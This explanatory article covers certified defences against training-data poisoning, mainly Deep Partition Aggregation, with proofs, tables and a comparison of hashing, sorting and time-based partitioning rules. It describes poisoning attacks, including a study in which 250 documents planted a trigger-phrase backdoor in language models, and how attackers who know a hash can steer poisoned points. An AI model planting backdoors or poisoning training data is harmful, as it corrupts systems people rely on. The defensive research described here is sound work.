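# How to split training data for certified defences against poisoning: hashing, feature-based rules and partitioning by time

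## Data poisoning and voting over separately trained models

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts, removes or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the model makes predictions that suit the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack, on a program that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. It also lists several later real-world cases.

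Gmail's spam filter learns in part from users marking messages as spam or not spam, and spammers can mark messages too. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) described how some of the most advanced spam groups reported masses of spam as "not spam", and counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. If enough false reports get into the training data, the filter's boundary between wanted and unwanted mail shifts, and the next spam campaign reaches the inbox.

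Other attackers want to make a model useless for everybody, change its answers on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. This is a good reason to measure an attacker's effort by the number of poisoned points, as the defences below do, rather than by the percentage of the data that is poisoned.

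### Certificates and average accuracy

Many defences look for suspicious training points and delete them, or change the training procedure so that a few bad points do less harm. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, describe a "cat and mouse" game in which attackers who know the defence soon break it. A certificate avoids this problem because it states an amount of poisoning that provably cannot change a given prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. If the certificate for an email is 3, an attacker must insert or delete at least four training points to change how the filter classifies it.

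The prediction may still be wrong, of course. A certificate is about stability, and a filter that calls every message spam is perfectly stable.

A certificate applies to an individual input, such as one email, and needs no assumption about distributions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reviews several earlier results that instead bound a model's overall accuracy on test data, usually with high probability, and assume that the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution. Those bounds provide no guarantee for any particular email.

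Even for the same model, the share of predictions certified individually can be lower than the accuracy guaranteed across the whole test set. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) give an example with two test inputs and an attacker who can flip either prediction but not both. Neither prediction has a certificate against that attacker, so the certified share is 0%. Yet if both predictions start out correct, accuracy cannot fall below 50%. In practice the gap can be small. For 50 models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and an attacker with a single point, they measured a certified share of 67.85% and a guaranteed accuracy of 68.79%.

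Most papers summarise their certificates with two numbers, certified accuracy and median certified robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the defence classifies correctly and certifies against a given attack budget, which limits what the attacker can do. The attacker may use the whole budget separately against each test input. Median certified robustness is the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. Wang and colleagues call the first measure the "certified fraction" and use "certified accuracy" for the bound on the average, so readers comparing papers could confuse the two.

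### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

Levine and Feizi's defence, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), splits the training set into k non-overlapping parts. An assignment rule determines which part each training point goes to. Levine and Feizi used a hash, a fixed function that turns a point's content into a number; the remainder after dividing that number by k identifies the part. The defender then trains k base models, each on only its own part.

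To classify a new input, the defender runs all k models on it, counts each model's prediction as one vote, and returns the class with the most votes, even if that is fewer than half. If classes tie, the one with the smallest index number wins.

Training also has to be deterministic, meaning that the same set of points always produces the same model. Neural network training is not deterministic by default, because the result depends on random choices and on the order of the points. Levine and Feizi sort the points within each part before training and fix the random seed. They use each part's number as its seed, because models trained with different seeds make less similar errors, which helps the vote.

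### The certificate and its proof

Let n(c) be the number of votes for the winning class c, and n(c′) the number for a rival class c′. Let t(c′) be 1 if the rival has the smaller index, and so would win a tie, and 0 if it has the larger. The certificate is

ρ = ⌊ ( n(c) − max over c′ ≠ c of ( n(c′) + t(c′) ) ) / 2 ⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The quantity before halving is the vote margin: the winner's votes minus those of the strongest rival, adjusted for ties. The theorem is that any training set that differs from the original by at most ρ insertions and deletions leads to the same prediction.

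To prove this, suppose that the attacker inserts or deletes one point. The hash depends only on the point itself, so every other point stays where it was and the contents of exactly one part change. Since training is deterministic, training on the other k − 1 parts produces the same models, which cast the same votes. At most one vote therefore changes. In the worst case, it moves from the winner to the strongest rival, which reduces the margin by two. After ρ insertions or deletions, the margin has shrunk by at most 2ρ. The winner still wins as long as 2ρ is no larger than the original margin, and solving for ρ gives the formula.

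Suppose 11 models vote 8, 2 and 1 for three classes. If the winner has a smaller index than the runner-up, the margin is 8 − 2 = 6 and the certificate is 3. Three poisoned points can at worst produce a 5–5 tie, which goes to the original winner. If the runner-up has the smaller index, the margin is 8 − (2 + 1) = 5 and the certificate is 2, which is half the margin rounded down. Three poisoned points could then change the prediction, because a 5–5 tie would go to the runner-up.

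Altering a point uses two units of the budget, since it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting the new one. Because its content differs, the new version may hash to a different part. One model then loses a point, another gains one, and both models' votes could change. A certificate of 3 therefore covers three insertions, or one alteration and one insertion, but not two alterations. In the example, two alterations could switch the votes of four models that had voted for the winner, changing the count from 8 against 2 to 4 against 6.

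Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the guarantee does not require a clean training set. The theorem compares two training sets and works in both directions, so a defender can count the votes of models trained on the data at hand, poisoned or not. If the certificate is 3 and the attacker has inserted no more than three points, the clean data, which nobody has seen, would have led to the same prediction.

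The same reasoning covers backdoors, because an input that carries a trigger has its own vote count like any other input. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, add the caveat that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data.

The proof assumes that a single poisoned point can change its model's vote to any class. This makes the argument simple and independent of the kind of model, but it also makes the certificates pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) improve on these certificates by analysing the internals of the base models, though they still rank partition-based voting as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

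### How many parts

No certificate can exceed about k/2 poisoned points, because even when all k models agree, an attacker needs to change only half of their votes. With 50 models the limit is about 25 points, and a certificate against 500 points requires at least 1,000 models.

Each extra part, however, leaves less data for every model. The models get worse and disagree more, so the margins that determine the certificates shrink relative to k. The original DPA results, published in 2021 and since improved on, show both effects. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

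| Data set | Parts (k) | Average points per part | Average accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
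| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On MNIST, models that each saw about 20 digits are right only half the time, but their vote is right on 93.36% of the test set and withstands 509 insertions or deletions for the median test image. Digits are easy to classify, and the wrong votes are presumably spread over the nine other classes. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 raises the maximum number of insertions or deletions the vote could withstand from 25 to 125, but the median falls from 9 to 5. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right on fewer than half of the images even without an attack, so there is no median to report.

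If 250 models were each right 35% of the time, an average image would get about 88 correct votes. If the other 162 votes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would get 18, and the certificate would be roughly 35. The actual median is 5, so either the wrong votes are concentrated on one plausible alternative, or the correct votes are concentrated on the easy images, or probably both.

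The median also leaves out part of the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that DPA's certified accuracy against 10 poisoned points is 46.44% with 50 parts and 44.31% with 250. Against 20 points, the figures are 19.36% and 34.01%. Against 50 points, the larger ensemble still certifies 13.55% of the test set, while the smaller one certifies nothing because 50 is far above the maximum it can tolerate. The best k therefore depends on how many poisoned points the defender expects, and the median alone may lead to a poor choice.

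Later work has improved these numbers without changing the basic trade-off. Wang and colleagues let the base models' training sets overlap in a controlled way, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 3.87 percentage points. Rezaei and colleagues added a second round of voting between the two leading classes, so that models that first voted for other classes still affect the result, and gained up to 4.73 points more on the same data.

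Voting defences are usually criticised for the computation and data they need. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) objects that they may require a defender to train and store thousands of models, run all of them for each prediction, and have perhaps thousands of times more data than one classifier needs. Wang and Feizi partly address this by making each base model narrower as the number of models grows. On a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images, they trained 16 models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. Prediction was still slower: at the smaller of two batch sizes, classifying the 50,000 validation images took 119.4 seconds with the 16 models and 14.8 seconds with the single model. With 16 models, the certificate can also cover at most 8 poisoned points, which is very few for a data set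 of that size. Ghitu and Wicker apply the same vote to text generation and cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, but they also leave the delay at inference time as an open problem.

### Who decides which point goes where

The proof depends on the assignment rule at only one step, which requires that inserting or deleting one point changes only one part. Assigning each point by a hash of its content meets this requirement. Assigning points to the parts in rotation, by order of arrival, does not, because removing the first point shifts all the others. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the argument to graphs, whose elements depend on one another, provided that the value of one element never affects which part another belongs to. Many rules besides hashing meet that condition, and they protect against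 different attackers.

In the spam campaign, for example, the ten thousand false reports are ten thousand poisoned points, and hashing their content scatters them over all k parts. With a few hundred or a few thousand models, no certificate can cover that many poisoned points. But suppose the reports come from 50 accounts and arrive within seven days. If every report from the same account went to the same part, the campaign could reach at most 50 models, and the defender could count the budget in accounts. Giving each week's reports their own part would instead limit the campaign to one or two models.

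These larger guarantees depend on something the attacker cannot change. Splitting by a content hash requires almost no such assumption, since the certificate holds even though the attacker writes the poisoned message and can choose which part it lands in. Splitting by account helps only to the extent that accounts are hard to get, and Bursztein describes black markets that routinely sell them. Splitting by week gives no protection against an attacker who can backdate a report.

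## What an assignment rule must satisfy

Levine and Feizi's single requirement is that the part a training point goes to must depend only on the value of that point. Gosch and colleagues relax this a little in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, where the rule may also use trusted data, which the attacker cannot change. The rule still may not depend on the other points, on how many there are, or on their order.

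The DPA proof uses this condition to show that ρ insertions and deletions change at most ρ parts, since every other point stays in the same part. Without the condition, a point that the attacker never touched could be in part 7 of the original set and part 8 of the poisoned one. Both parts would then differ although the attacker had added nothing to either, so the number of poisoned points would no longer limit the number of changed parts.

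The proof does not require the rule to be random or secret, or the parts to be equal in size. Even a rule that sends every point to part 1 satisfies the condition. With 50 parts, one model would train on all the data and 49 on nothing. If a model with no data always predicts class 0, every input gets at least 49 votes for class 0 and a certificate of at least 24. The certificate is valid, but the classifier is useless because it predicts class 0 for every input. Levine and Feizi recommend parts of roughly equal size for the sake of accuracy.

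### Rules based on position

Splitting a file by row number fails. The table shows the effect of deleting one row from a file of nine, A to I, split into three parts. It compares splitting by a content hash (with made-up hash values), splitting into consecutive blocks, and assigning rows to the parts in rotation.

| Rule | Original parts | After deleting A | After deleting D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of content | ACH, BDI, EFG | CH, BDI, EFG | ACH, BI, EFG |
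| Consecutive blocks | ABC, DEF, GHI | BCD, EFG, HI | ABC, EFG, HI |
| Rotation | ADG, BEH, CFI | BEH, CFI, DG | AEH, BFI, CG |

Under the hash, each deletion changes one part. With blocks, deleting A moves a row across every boundary and changes all three parts. With rotation, deleting A moves every later row to a different part. Two of the three groups keep the same rows under new part numbers, but their models can still change because DPA uses the part number as the random seed. Deleting D under rotation changes which rows are grouped together.

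If a file of 50,000 rows is split into 50 parts, deleting one row near the top can therefore change all 50 models. The vote can withstand at most 25 changed models, so the defence can't certify against even one deletion.

Shuffling the rows with a fixed seed before cutting the file into parts always gives the same parts for the same file. But removing one row can move most of the others to different parts, because the shuffle depends on the number of rows. With 49,999 rows instead of 50,000, the same seed will generally produce an unrelated order. With 50 parts, about 2% of the rows would stay in their part by chance and the other 98% would move.

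Whether an assignment rule can safely use a row's position depends on the attacker. If the attacker can overwrite rows but cannot add, remove or reorder them, every row keeps its position, so the rule can treat position as trusted data. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) splits the data into consecutive blocks for this attacker, and switches to hashing when the attacker can also reorder the examples. A seeded shuffle would also work against an attacker who can only overwrite rows. This restriction rarely holds for data from the web or from users, since anyone who can submit a row can usually also decline to submit one.

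An assignment rule that uses a hash can also still depend on the order of the data. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, hash each point into a group, then deal each group's points out in turn to as many as 21 random forests. This gives the forests equally large and similarly mixed training sets, but deleting a point early in a group shifts every later point in that group by one forest. One deletion can therefore change more than 10 forests, the most that a vote of 21 can withstand, so DPA's certificate would not cover even one deletion.

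Anisetti and colleagues tested their defence against random corruption instead of computing certificates, so their finding that even the smallest ensemble protects against flipped labels is unaffected. Their hash uses only a point's features, so flipping a label doesn't move any point to a different partition as long as the rows keep their order. DPA's certificate should therefore hold for their rule against label flips, the only kind of corruption that seriously hurt an ordinary random forest in their tests. It would not hold against their other attacks, which change the features and therefore the hash.

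### Leaks between parts

The certificate can be void even if the rule meets the condition, because the proof also requires an unchanged part of the training data to produce an unchanged model. That may not hold if the defender computes something from the whole training set and passes it to every model.

It is easy to make this mistake when normalising data. Before training an image classifier, programmers usually subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. Levine and Feizi noticed that a published baseline they had adapted calculated these constants from the entire training set, even when the model trained on a small subset. They called this a minor error and recalculated the constants from each part separately.

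For images the effect is tiny, because one extra picture among 50,000 moves the average by at most about 1/50,000 of the pixel range. But every model then trains on slightly different numbers, and even a small difference invalidates the proof. With other data the effect can be large. In a table of 50,000 incomes, one false entry of a trillion dollars raises the average by $20 million and makes all the real incomes nearly identical after scaling.

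Researchers on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a trained model, have found the same problem. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that removing near-duplicates from the whole data set undermines the privacy guarantee, because a single record can determine whether several others are kept. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) extends the analysis to other steps, including scaling and filling in missing values, and calculates how much each one weakens the guarantee.

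The lesson also applies to voting defences, except for exact duplicates. These have the same content hash and go to the same part, so removing them across the whole set is harmless. Near-duplicates usually hash to different parts, and one inserted message could cause messages to be removed from several parts. The defender can avoid this by removing near-duplicates separately within each part.

A vocabulary shared by all the groups can also let one poisoned example affect several of them. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, apply partition voting to software that infers a small program from examples, such as "Ada Lovelace" becoming "Ada". They split the examples into groups, infer one program from each group and combine the programs' outputs by vote. The programs are built from constants and templates, which Si and Zhang extract once, from clean examples,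 before splitting. They acknowledge that this favours the defence. If the system extracted the constants and templates again from corrupted examples, one bad row could change several groups' programs and invalidate the certificate. A language model's tokeniser, which divides text into units, would cause the same problem if the defender built it from text that an attacker could poison.

The most tempting leak is a shared feature extractor, a network that turns raw images into useful features. In a variant of DPA for attackers who can only flip labels, Levine and Feizi train the extractor on all images without their labels, then train a small classifier on each part's labels. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this raises the average accuracy of a base model from 23.20% to 75.83%. The median certified robustness is 392 label flips.

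All of this depends on the images being trusted. An attacker who inserts even one image may change the extractor, and with it all 1,000 models. The certificate against insertions is therefore zero, despite the figure of 392. To get the accuracy without this assumption, a defender has to train the extractor on separate data that the attacker cannot reach.

Tuning can also connect the models, which is easier to overlook. If a defender picks the number of training steps by checking accuracy on a shared validation set, an attacker who poisons that set can affect every model. Gosch and colleagues fix most settings in advance and choose each model's stopping point using half of the data in its own part.

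Even if the parts are perfectly isolated, the certificate depends on deterministic training. Wang and colleagues consider this "hardly an issue", since most learning algorithms can be made deterministic. But fixing the random seed may not be enough, because graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. The defender therefore also has to select deterministic operations.

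### Trusted data and points that reach several parts

In some useful designs, a training point can reach more than one part, either on purpose or unavoidably. The generalised theorem of Gosch and colleagues covers these designs by counting how many parts a poisoned point can reach.

The training data consists of a set T of trusted objects and a set O of objects that the attacker may poison. An object could be a whole training example or only its label. The assignment rule is a deterministic function h(T, o) of the trusted set and one poisonable object o. Part i, the data available to model i, contains all of T plus every o for which h(T, o) leaves remainder i when divided by k. For ordinary DPA, T is empty and O is the whole training set. For the label-flipping variant, T holds the images and O holds the labels.

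The defender then chooses a way to measure the size of an attack, such as the number of insertions and deletions. The number d_h is the most parts that one unit of attack can change under the rule h. The prediction stays the same as long as

d_h × (attack size) ≤ ⌊ vote margin / 2 ⌋

The right-hand side is the DPA certificate. The proof is nearly the same, except that an attack of size r can now alter up to d_h × r models instead of r.

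Suppose 50 models vote 33 to 17 and the winner also wins ties. The margin is 16 and half of it is 8.

| Parts that one change can reach (d_h) | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 |
| 50 (any change can reshuffle everything) | 0 |

With d_h = 4, the margin is large enough to tolerate two changes, which reach at most eight models, but not three, which could reach twelve. In the last row, a prediction cannot be certified against a single change, even if all 50 models agree, because half the margin is then 25 and one change can reach all 50 models.

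The value of d_h depends on both the rule and the unit of attack. An altered point may affect two parts, so a defender can count it as two units with d_h = 1 or as one unit with d_h = 2. Either way, a halved margin of 8 covers four alterations. Other choices of unit do make a difference. In the spam example, if the attack is measured in accounts, d_h can be as high as k when the rule hashes each report's content, but it is 1 when the rule hashes a trustworthy account number.

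Wang and colleagues use overlapping training sets, so d_h exceeds 1 by design. Each point goes to d models instead of one, and the defender trains kd models instead of k. With d = 4, the 50 models become 200. If the votes keep the same proportions, they split 132 to 68. Half the margin is 32, and dividing by 4 gives 8 changes again, because the ensemble grows by the same factor as the number of models each point reaches.

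Wang and colleagues improve on this by checking which models share a point. Suppose four models use a certain point, and two vote for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for another class. In the worst case, all four end up voting for the runner-up. The two votes that leave the winner reduce the margin by 2 each, the vote for the other class reduces it by 1, and the existing vote for the runner-up doesn't change it. The margin therefore falls by 5, compared with the 8 allowed for in the general theorem. The bound based on d_h is safe for any design, but sometimes needlessly pessimistic.

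### Secret hash keys

Levine and Feizi's hash is public, so an attacker can work out which partition a poisoned image will go into. A defender could mix a secret key into the hash to prevent this.

Keeping the key secret would not make the certificate larger. The certificate already covers every training set within the attack budget, including the one where each poisoned point lands in a different part and changes that part's vote from the winner to the runner-up. An attacker who doesn't know the key might still produce that training set by luck, so a guarantee without exceptions has to cover it. This argument rests on the form of the theorem, not on experiments.

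In related theoretical work, Gao and colleagues rely on secrecy instead. Their learner trains one model on a small random sample that the attacker cannot predict. With a million examples, 100 of them poisoned, their formula gives a sample of 100, which has at most a 1% chance of containing any poison. The result does not certify individual predictions, and it no longer holds if the attacker learns which 100 examples the learner will draw. Against an attacker who knows the learner's random choices, Gao and colleagues use hashing and voting and do obtain certificates.

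*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that learners can be designed to do as well with a public random seed as with a private one. It studies error over a data distribution, not certificates for single predictions, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

In practice a secret key may still make attacks harder. If a single poisoned point is enough to flip a model in the earlier vote of 33 to 17, an attacker who knows the key needs nine points, each in a different part whose model votes for the winner. Without the key, some points land in the same part or hit models that already vote for the runner-up, so the attacker needs about 16 on average. The gap widens if models are harder to flip. If flipping a model takes 20 poisoned points in its part, an attacker with the key needs 180, while one who scatters points blindly needs roughly 850.

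There is little evidence on how real attacks compare with these estimates. Si and Zhang tested their defence with known groups and with hidden random ones. Hiding the groups raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 12.5% on one set of artificial tasks, but left it at 0 on 79 public tasks. The public tasks had only three examples in three groups, and the attacker could corrupt two of them, which is a majority however the defender arranges the groups. The test provides almost no evidence about an ensemble of hundreds of models.

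Gosch and colleagues point out that nobody has yet developed a strong attack tailored to partitioned ensembles, even for the case where the attacker knows the hash. They designed poisoned graph connections against a single model and tried them on an ensemble of 800, but the attack mostly failed. Until better attacks exist, it is hard to measure how much hiding the hash key helps in practice.

A defender who uses a key should fix it before looking at the training data. Suppose the defender instead tries 20 keys and keeps the one whose ensemble scores best on a validation set. The choice then depends on points an attacker could poison, and a single insertion could change which key is chosen and reshuffle every part. This voids the certificate, just as the seeded shuffle does.

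## Hashing and sorting points into parts

DPA assigns each training point to a part by hashing its content and taking the remainder after dividing the hash value by k, the number of parts. If an image hashes to 26,117 and there are 50 parts, the remainder is 17 and the image goes to part 17. The defender chooses which data to hash and which function to use, and these choices affect how many models an attack can reach and how accurate the models are.

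### What to hash

Suppose an attacker changes the label on a training photograph from "cat" to "dog". If the hash covers both the photograph and the label, and there are 50 parts, the relabelled point has a 98% chance of moving to a different part, say from part 12 to part 31. The votes of the models trained on those two parts may then change. If the hash covers only the photograph, the point stays in part 12 and the new label affects only one model.

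Leaving the label out of the hash therefore doubles the number of label flips that a certificate covers. In the earlier vote of 33 to 17, half the margin is 8, so the defender can certify eight flips if the label is left out and four if it is included.

Levine and Feizi hash only the pixels, so even ordinary DPA has this advantage. With their hash, a certificate of ρ holds against any attack for which

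insertions + deletions + label flips + 2 × altered inputs ≤ ρ

Their median certificate of 9 on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts covers nine wrong labels, for example, or four altered photographs and one wrong label.

Excluding the label from the hash also limits an attacker who inserts one photograph ten times under ten different labels. All ten copies go to the same part, whereas a hash that included the label could send them to ten different parts.

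*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* applies the same idea to networks, such as scientific papers connected by citations. Gosch and colleagues assign each paper's label to a part by hashing the paper's features, which they assume the attacker cannot change. For a connection, they join the two papers' features in both orders, hash each version and add the results, so the sum is the same whichever paper comes first in the file. Adding or removing a connection changes one part, and replacing a connection can change two.

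It also matters at which stage of the data pipeline the defender computes the hash. The traffic sign images in GTSRB range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels. Levine and Feizi resize them all to 48 × 48 for training but hash the originals. Hashing the resized images would also have met the independence condition, since resizing one image does not involve any other.

Normalising images with the average of the whole data set before hashing them would violate it, because one inserted image could then change the hash values of all the others.

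### Which hash function to use

Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values in an image and assign it to a part using the remainder after dividing by k, the number of parts. They recommend a hash whose range is much larger than k, so that the remainders are spread roughly evenly. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 255, so the sum can be as large as 199,920. If the sums covered only a few hundred values and k were 3,000, most parts would be empty and the others would each contain images of similar brightness.

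Later defences by Wang et al. and Rezaei et al. kept the pixel sum, which is very easy to manipulate. To move an image from part 12 to part 30, an attacker can brighten one pixel by 18 levels, or 18 pixels by one level each, without anyone noticing.

Wang and Feizi consider the pixel sum reasonable for research, but complain that it has led people to assume wrongly that attackers can easily choose which base model to poison. They propose a weighted sum instead. The defender picks a large prime p and a random weight between 0 and p − 1 for each pixel. The defender then multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds the products and takes the remainder after division by p.

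Any two different images then have at most a 1/p chance of receiving the same hash value. This is because, once the weights of all pixels except one where the images differ are fixed, only one of the p possible weights for that pixel makes the two sums equal. Wang and Feizi used a prime just above 2⁴⁸ and two independent sets of weights. For the 1.28 million images in their training set, the probability of any collision was about 10⁻¹⁷.

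However, this makes choosing a part harder only if the attacker doesn't know the weights. An attacker who knows them can hash a candidate image, change a pixel if the image lands in the wrong part, and try again. With 1,000 parts, this takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which a computer can do quickly.

The same is true of MD5, the hash function that Gosch and colleagues used in their experiments. MD5 turns any data into a 128-bit number, and changing one pixel gives an apparently unrelated number. But the attacker needs only the right remainder, and about one in every k variants has it. Wang and Feizi's objection therefore holds for a secret hash but not for a public one, although the certificate is the same in both cases.

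A hash with few collisions also saves time. DPA sorts the points within each part before training, and the earlier implementations compared images pixel by pixel. For N images with D values each, this takes time proportional to DN log N in the worst case. Wang and Feizi sort by hash value instead, which requires reading each image only once and takes time proportional to N(log N + D). Their images have 12,288 values each, so the difference can be large.

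An attacker who knows the weights might insert an image with the same hash value as a clean one, leaving their order ambiguous. The certificate still holds, because both images are in the same part and the proof already counts that part as changed.

### Copies and near-copies

Exact copies have the same hash value, so an attacker who inserts a thousand copies of one poisoned image affects only one model and can change at most one vote, even if that model learns little else.

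A certificate of ρ therefore covers any number of copies of up to ρ different points. This is hard to see from the formal statements of the theorem, which count copies in different ways. Levine and Feizi define the training data as a set, in which an identical copy adds nothing. Wang and colleagues define it as a multiset, in which each copy is a separate insertion. By the second definition, a thousand copies count as a thousand insertions, which no ensemble of fewer than 2,000 models could certify. Counting the changed parts instead gives a much stronger guarantee against this attack.

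It is easy to evade, though. Suppose the attacker makes a thousand variants of the image, each with a small change to its pixels, and the hash scatters them at random. With 50 parts, the variants will almost certainly reach all 50. With 1,000 parts, they will reach about 632, because some will land in the same part, and with 3,000 parts, about 850. An attacker who knows the hash can avoid this and reach 1,000 parts in the last two cases.

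With the pixel sum, unlike MD5, brightening any single pixel by one level always moves an image to the next part, so variants that each have a different pixel brightened by one level all end up in the same part. To spread variants across parts, an attacker has to vary the total change in brightness.

A defender can stop the simplest variants by standardising the data before hashing it. A spam filter could convert messages to lower case and remove punctuation and spaces, so that "Cheap pills" and "CHEAP PILLS!!!" go to the same part, although spammers could still reach other parts by changing a word. The certificate remains valid because standardisation depends only on the message itself, and it now covers any number of messages that become identical after standardisation.

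Copies can also be a problem in clean data. If 60,000 emails are divided into 3,000 parts and half of them are the same newsletter, one part receives all 30,000 copies, while the parts average only 10 other emails each. When the newsletter arrives again, 2,999 of the 3,000 models have not been trained on it.

Gao and colleagues had to handle this because they wanted a theorem that holds for every data distribution, including those in which some examples are very common. They hash each example together with its occurrence number, so the first copy of the newsletter is hashed as "newsletter, 1", the second as "newsletter, 2" and so on, which spreads the copies over many parts. Inserting another copy only adds the next number, and deleting any copy amounts to removing the last number, since the copies are interchangeable. Each insertion or deletion therefore still changes only one part.

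But occurrence numbers also spread out copies of a poisoned point, so a thousand copies reach as many parts as a thousand variants would. Spam campaigns send near-identical messages in bulk, so a spam filter would probably do better without occurrence numbers. A data set in which a few legitimate examples make up much of the traffic may need them.

### Why hashing gives uneven parts

Even an ideal hash does not produce parts of equal size. If it sends each of m points to one of k parts with equal probability, the number of points in a part has mean m/k and standard deviation

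√( (m/k) × (1 − 1/k) )

When 60,000 MNIST images are split into 3,000 parts, the mean part size is 20 and the standard deviation is 4.47. About two thirds of the parts will have between 16 and 24 images. Around 30 will have ten or fewer, and the smallest and largest parts will typically have about 7 and 37.

Part sizes vary much less relative to their mean when the parts are large. Dividing CIFAR-10 into 50 parts gives an average of 1,000 images per part, with a standard deviation of 31, or 3% of the mean. The standard deviation for the 3,000 MNIST parts is 22% of the mean.

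Uneven parts usually make the base models worse on average, because additional training examples reduce a model's error by less and less. Suppose a model misclassifies 70% of test images after training on 10 examples, 42% after 20 and 30% after 30. Two models trained on 20 examples each have an average error of 42%. If one trains on 10 and the other on 30, the average rises to 50%.

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. If a function is convex, meaning its curve bends upwards as this error curve does, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average input. Levine and Feizi predict from this that equal parts will give the most accurate base models.

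Some data sets have so few labels that the size of the parts matters far more than their evenness. Gosch and colleagues use Cora-ML, a citation network whose papers fall into seven classes. Splitting the labels of the 40% of papers used for training into 281 parts leaves an average of four labels in each, so a typical part cannot include every class. By the same calculation as for MNIST, a uniform hash would leave about five models with no labels. With only 80 parts, the vote was right on about 40% of the papers, compared with 78.77% for one model trained on all the labels.

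To make up for having few real labels, each model generates more by spreading those labels to connected papers and adding its own most confident predictions. The models do this separately, so a poisoned label still affects only one of them.

### Sorting when the inputs are trusted

If the attacker can change labels but not inputs, the defender can make the parts equal in size. A company might face such an attacker if it has its own photographs and pays outside workers to label them. The label-flipping variant of DPA, which Levine and Feizi call Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), is designed for this setting.

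SS-DPA sorts the images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels. It compares the first pixel, then the second if the first is equal, and so on. It then assigns the sorted images one at a time to the k parts in turn, so part sizes differ by at most one. Because the workers' labels don't affect the order, a false label cannot move any image and changes only the part that contains its own image.

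Many algorithms for learning from partly labelled data would have to process the whole image collection once per model, so training time would grow with k, the number of models. Levine and Feizi avoid this by training the shared feature extractor only once. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, training the classifier for each part took about 20 seconds.

SS-DPA's median certified robustness was 392 label flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 175 for the best earlier method. On MNIST, it was 645, compared with fewer than 200.

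The sorting and the sharing are both unsafe if the attacker can insert an input. For example, the attacker could insert an input with the value 5 among six inputs with the sort values 3, 8, 12, 15, 21 and 30.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 15 | 8, 21 | 12, 30 |
| After inserting 5 | 3, 12, 30 | 5, 15 | 8, 21 |

Every part has changed. The attacker can also choose how much damage to do, because a completely black image sorts first and moves every other image along by one place. In a real collection, this one image could change all k models.

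Switching back to a hash would solve the sorting problem, but the shared feature extractor would still learn from the inserted image. To certify against insertions, the defender has to give up both the sorting and the shared images, which is why ordinary DPA has much smaller certificates on CIFAR-10.

SS-DPA doesn't apply to the spam example. Spammers write messages as well as reporting them falsely, so the defender cannot trust the text.

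Repeated images can cause a problem even when all the inputs are trusted. Suppose the data set contains the same photograph twice, labelled "cat" in one copy and "dog" in the other, and the defender includes the label in the sort. Flipping one label could then make the two copies swap places and affect two parts. The definition of SS-DPA avoids this by sorting the unique images and sending every copy of an image to the same part. The certificate then counts the distinct images whose labels the attacker has changed, however many copies each one has. None of Levine and Feizi's data sets contained repeated images, so their code only checks for repeats before sorting.

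### How much sorting helps

Levine and Feizi compared hashing and sorting by running SS-DPA with each. The hash excluded labels, so the certificates were valid in both cases.

| Data set | Parts (k) | Average labels per part | Median certified label flips: hash | Median certified label flips: sort | Base model accuracy: hash | Base model accuracy: sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 460 | 485 | 78.64% | 80.77% |
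| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 606 | 645 | 55.04% | 57.65% |
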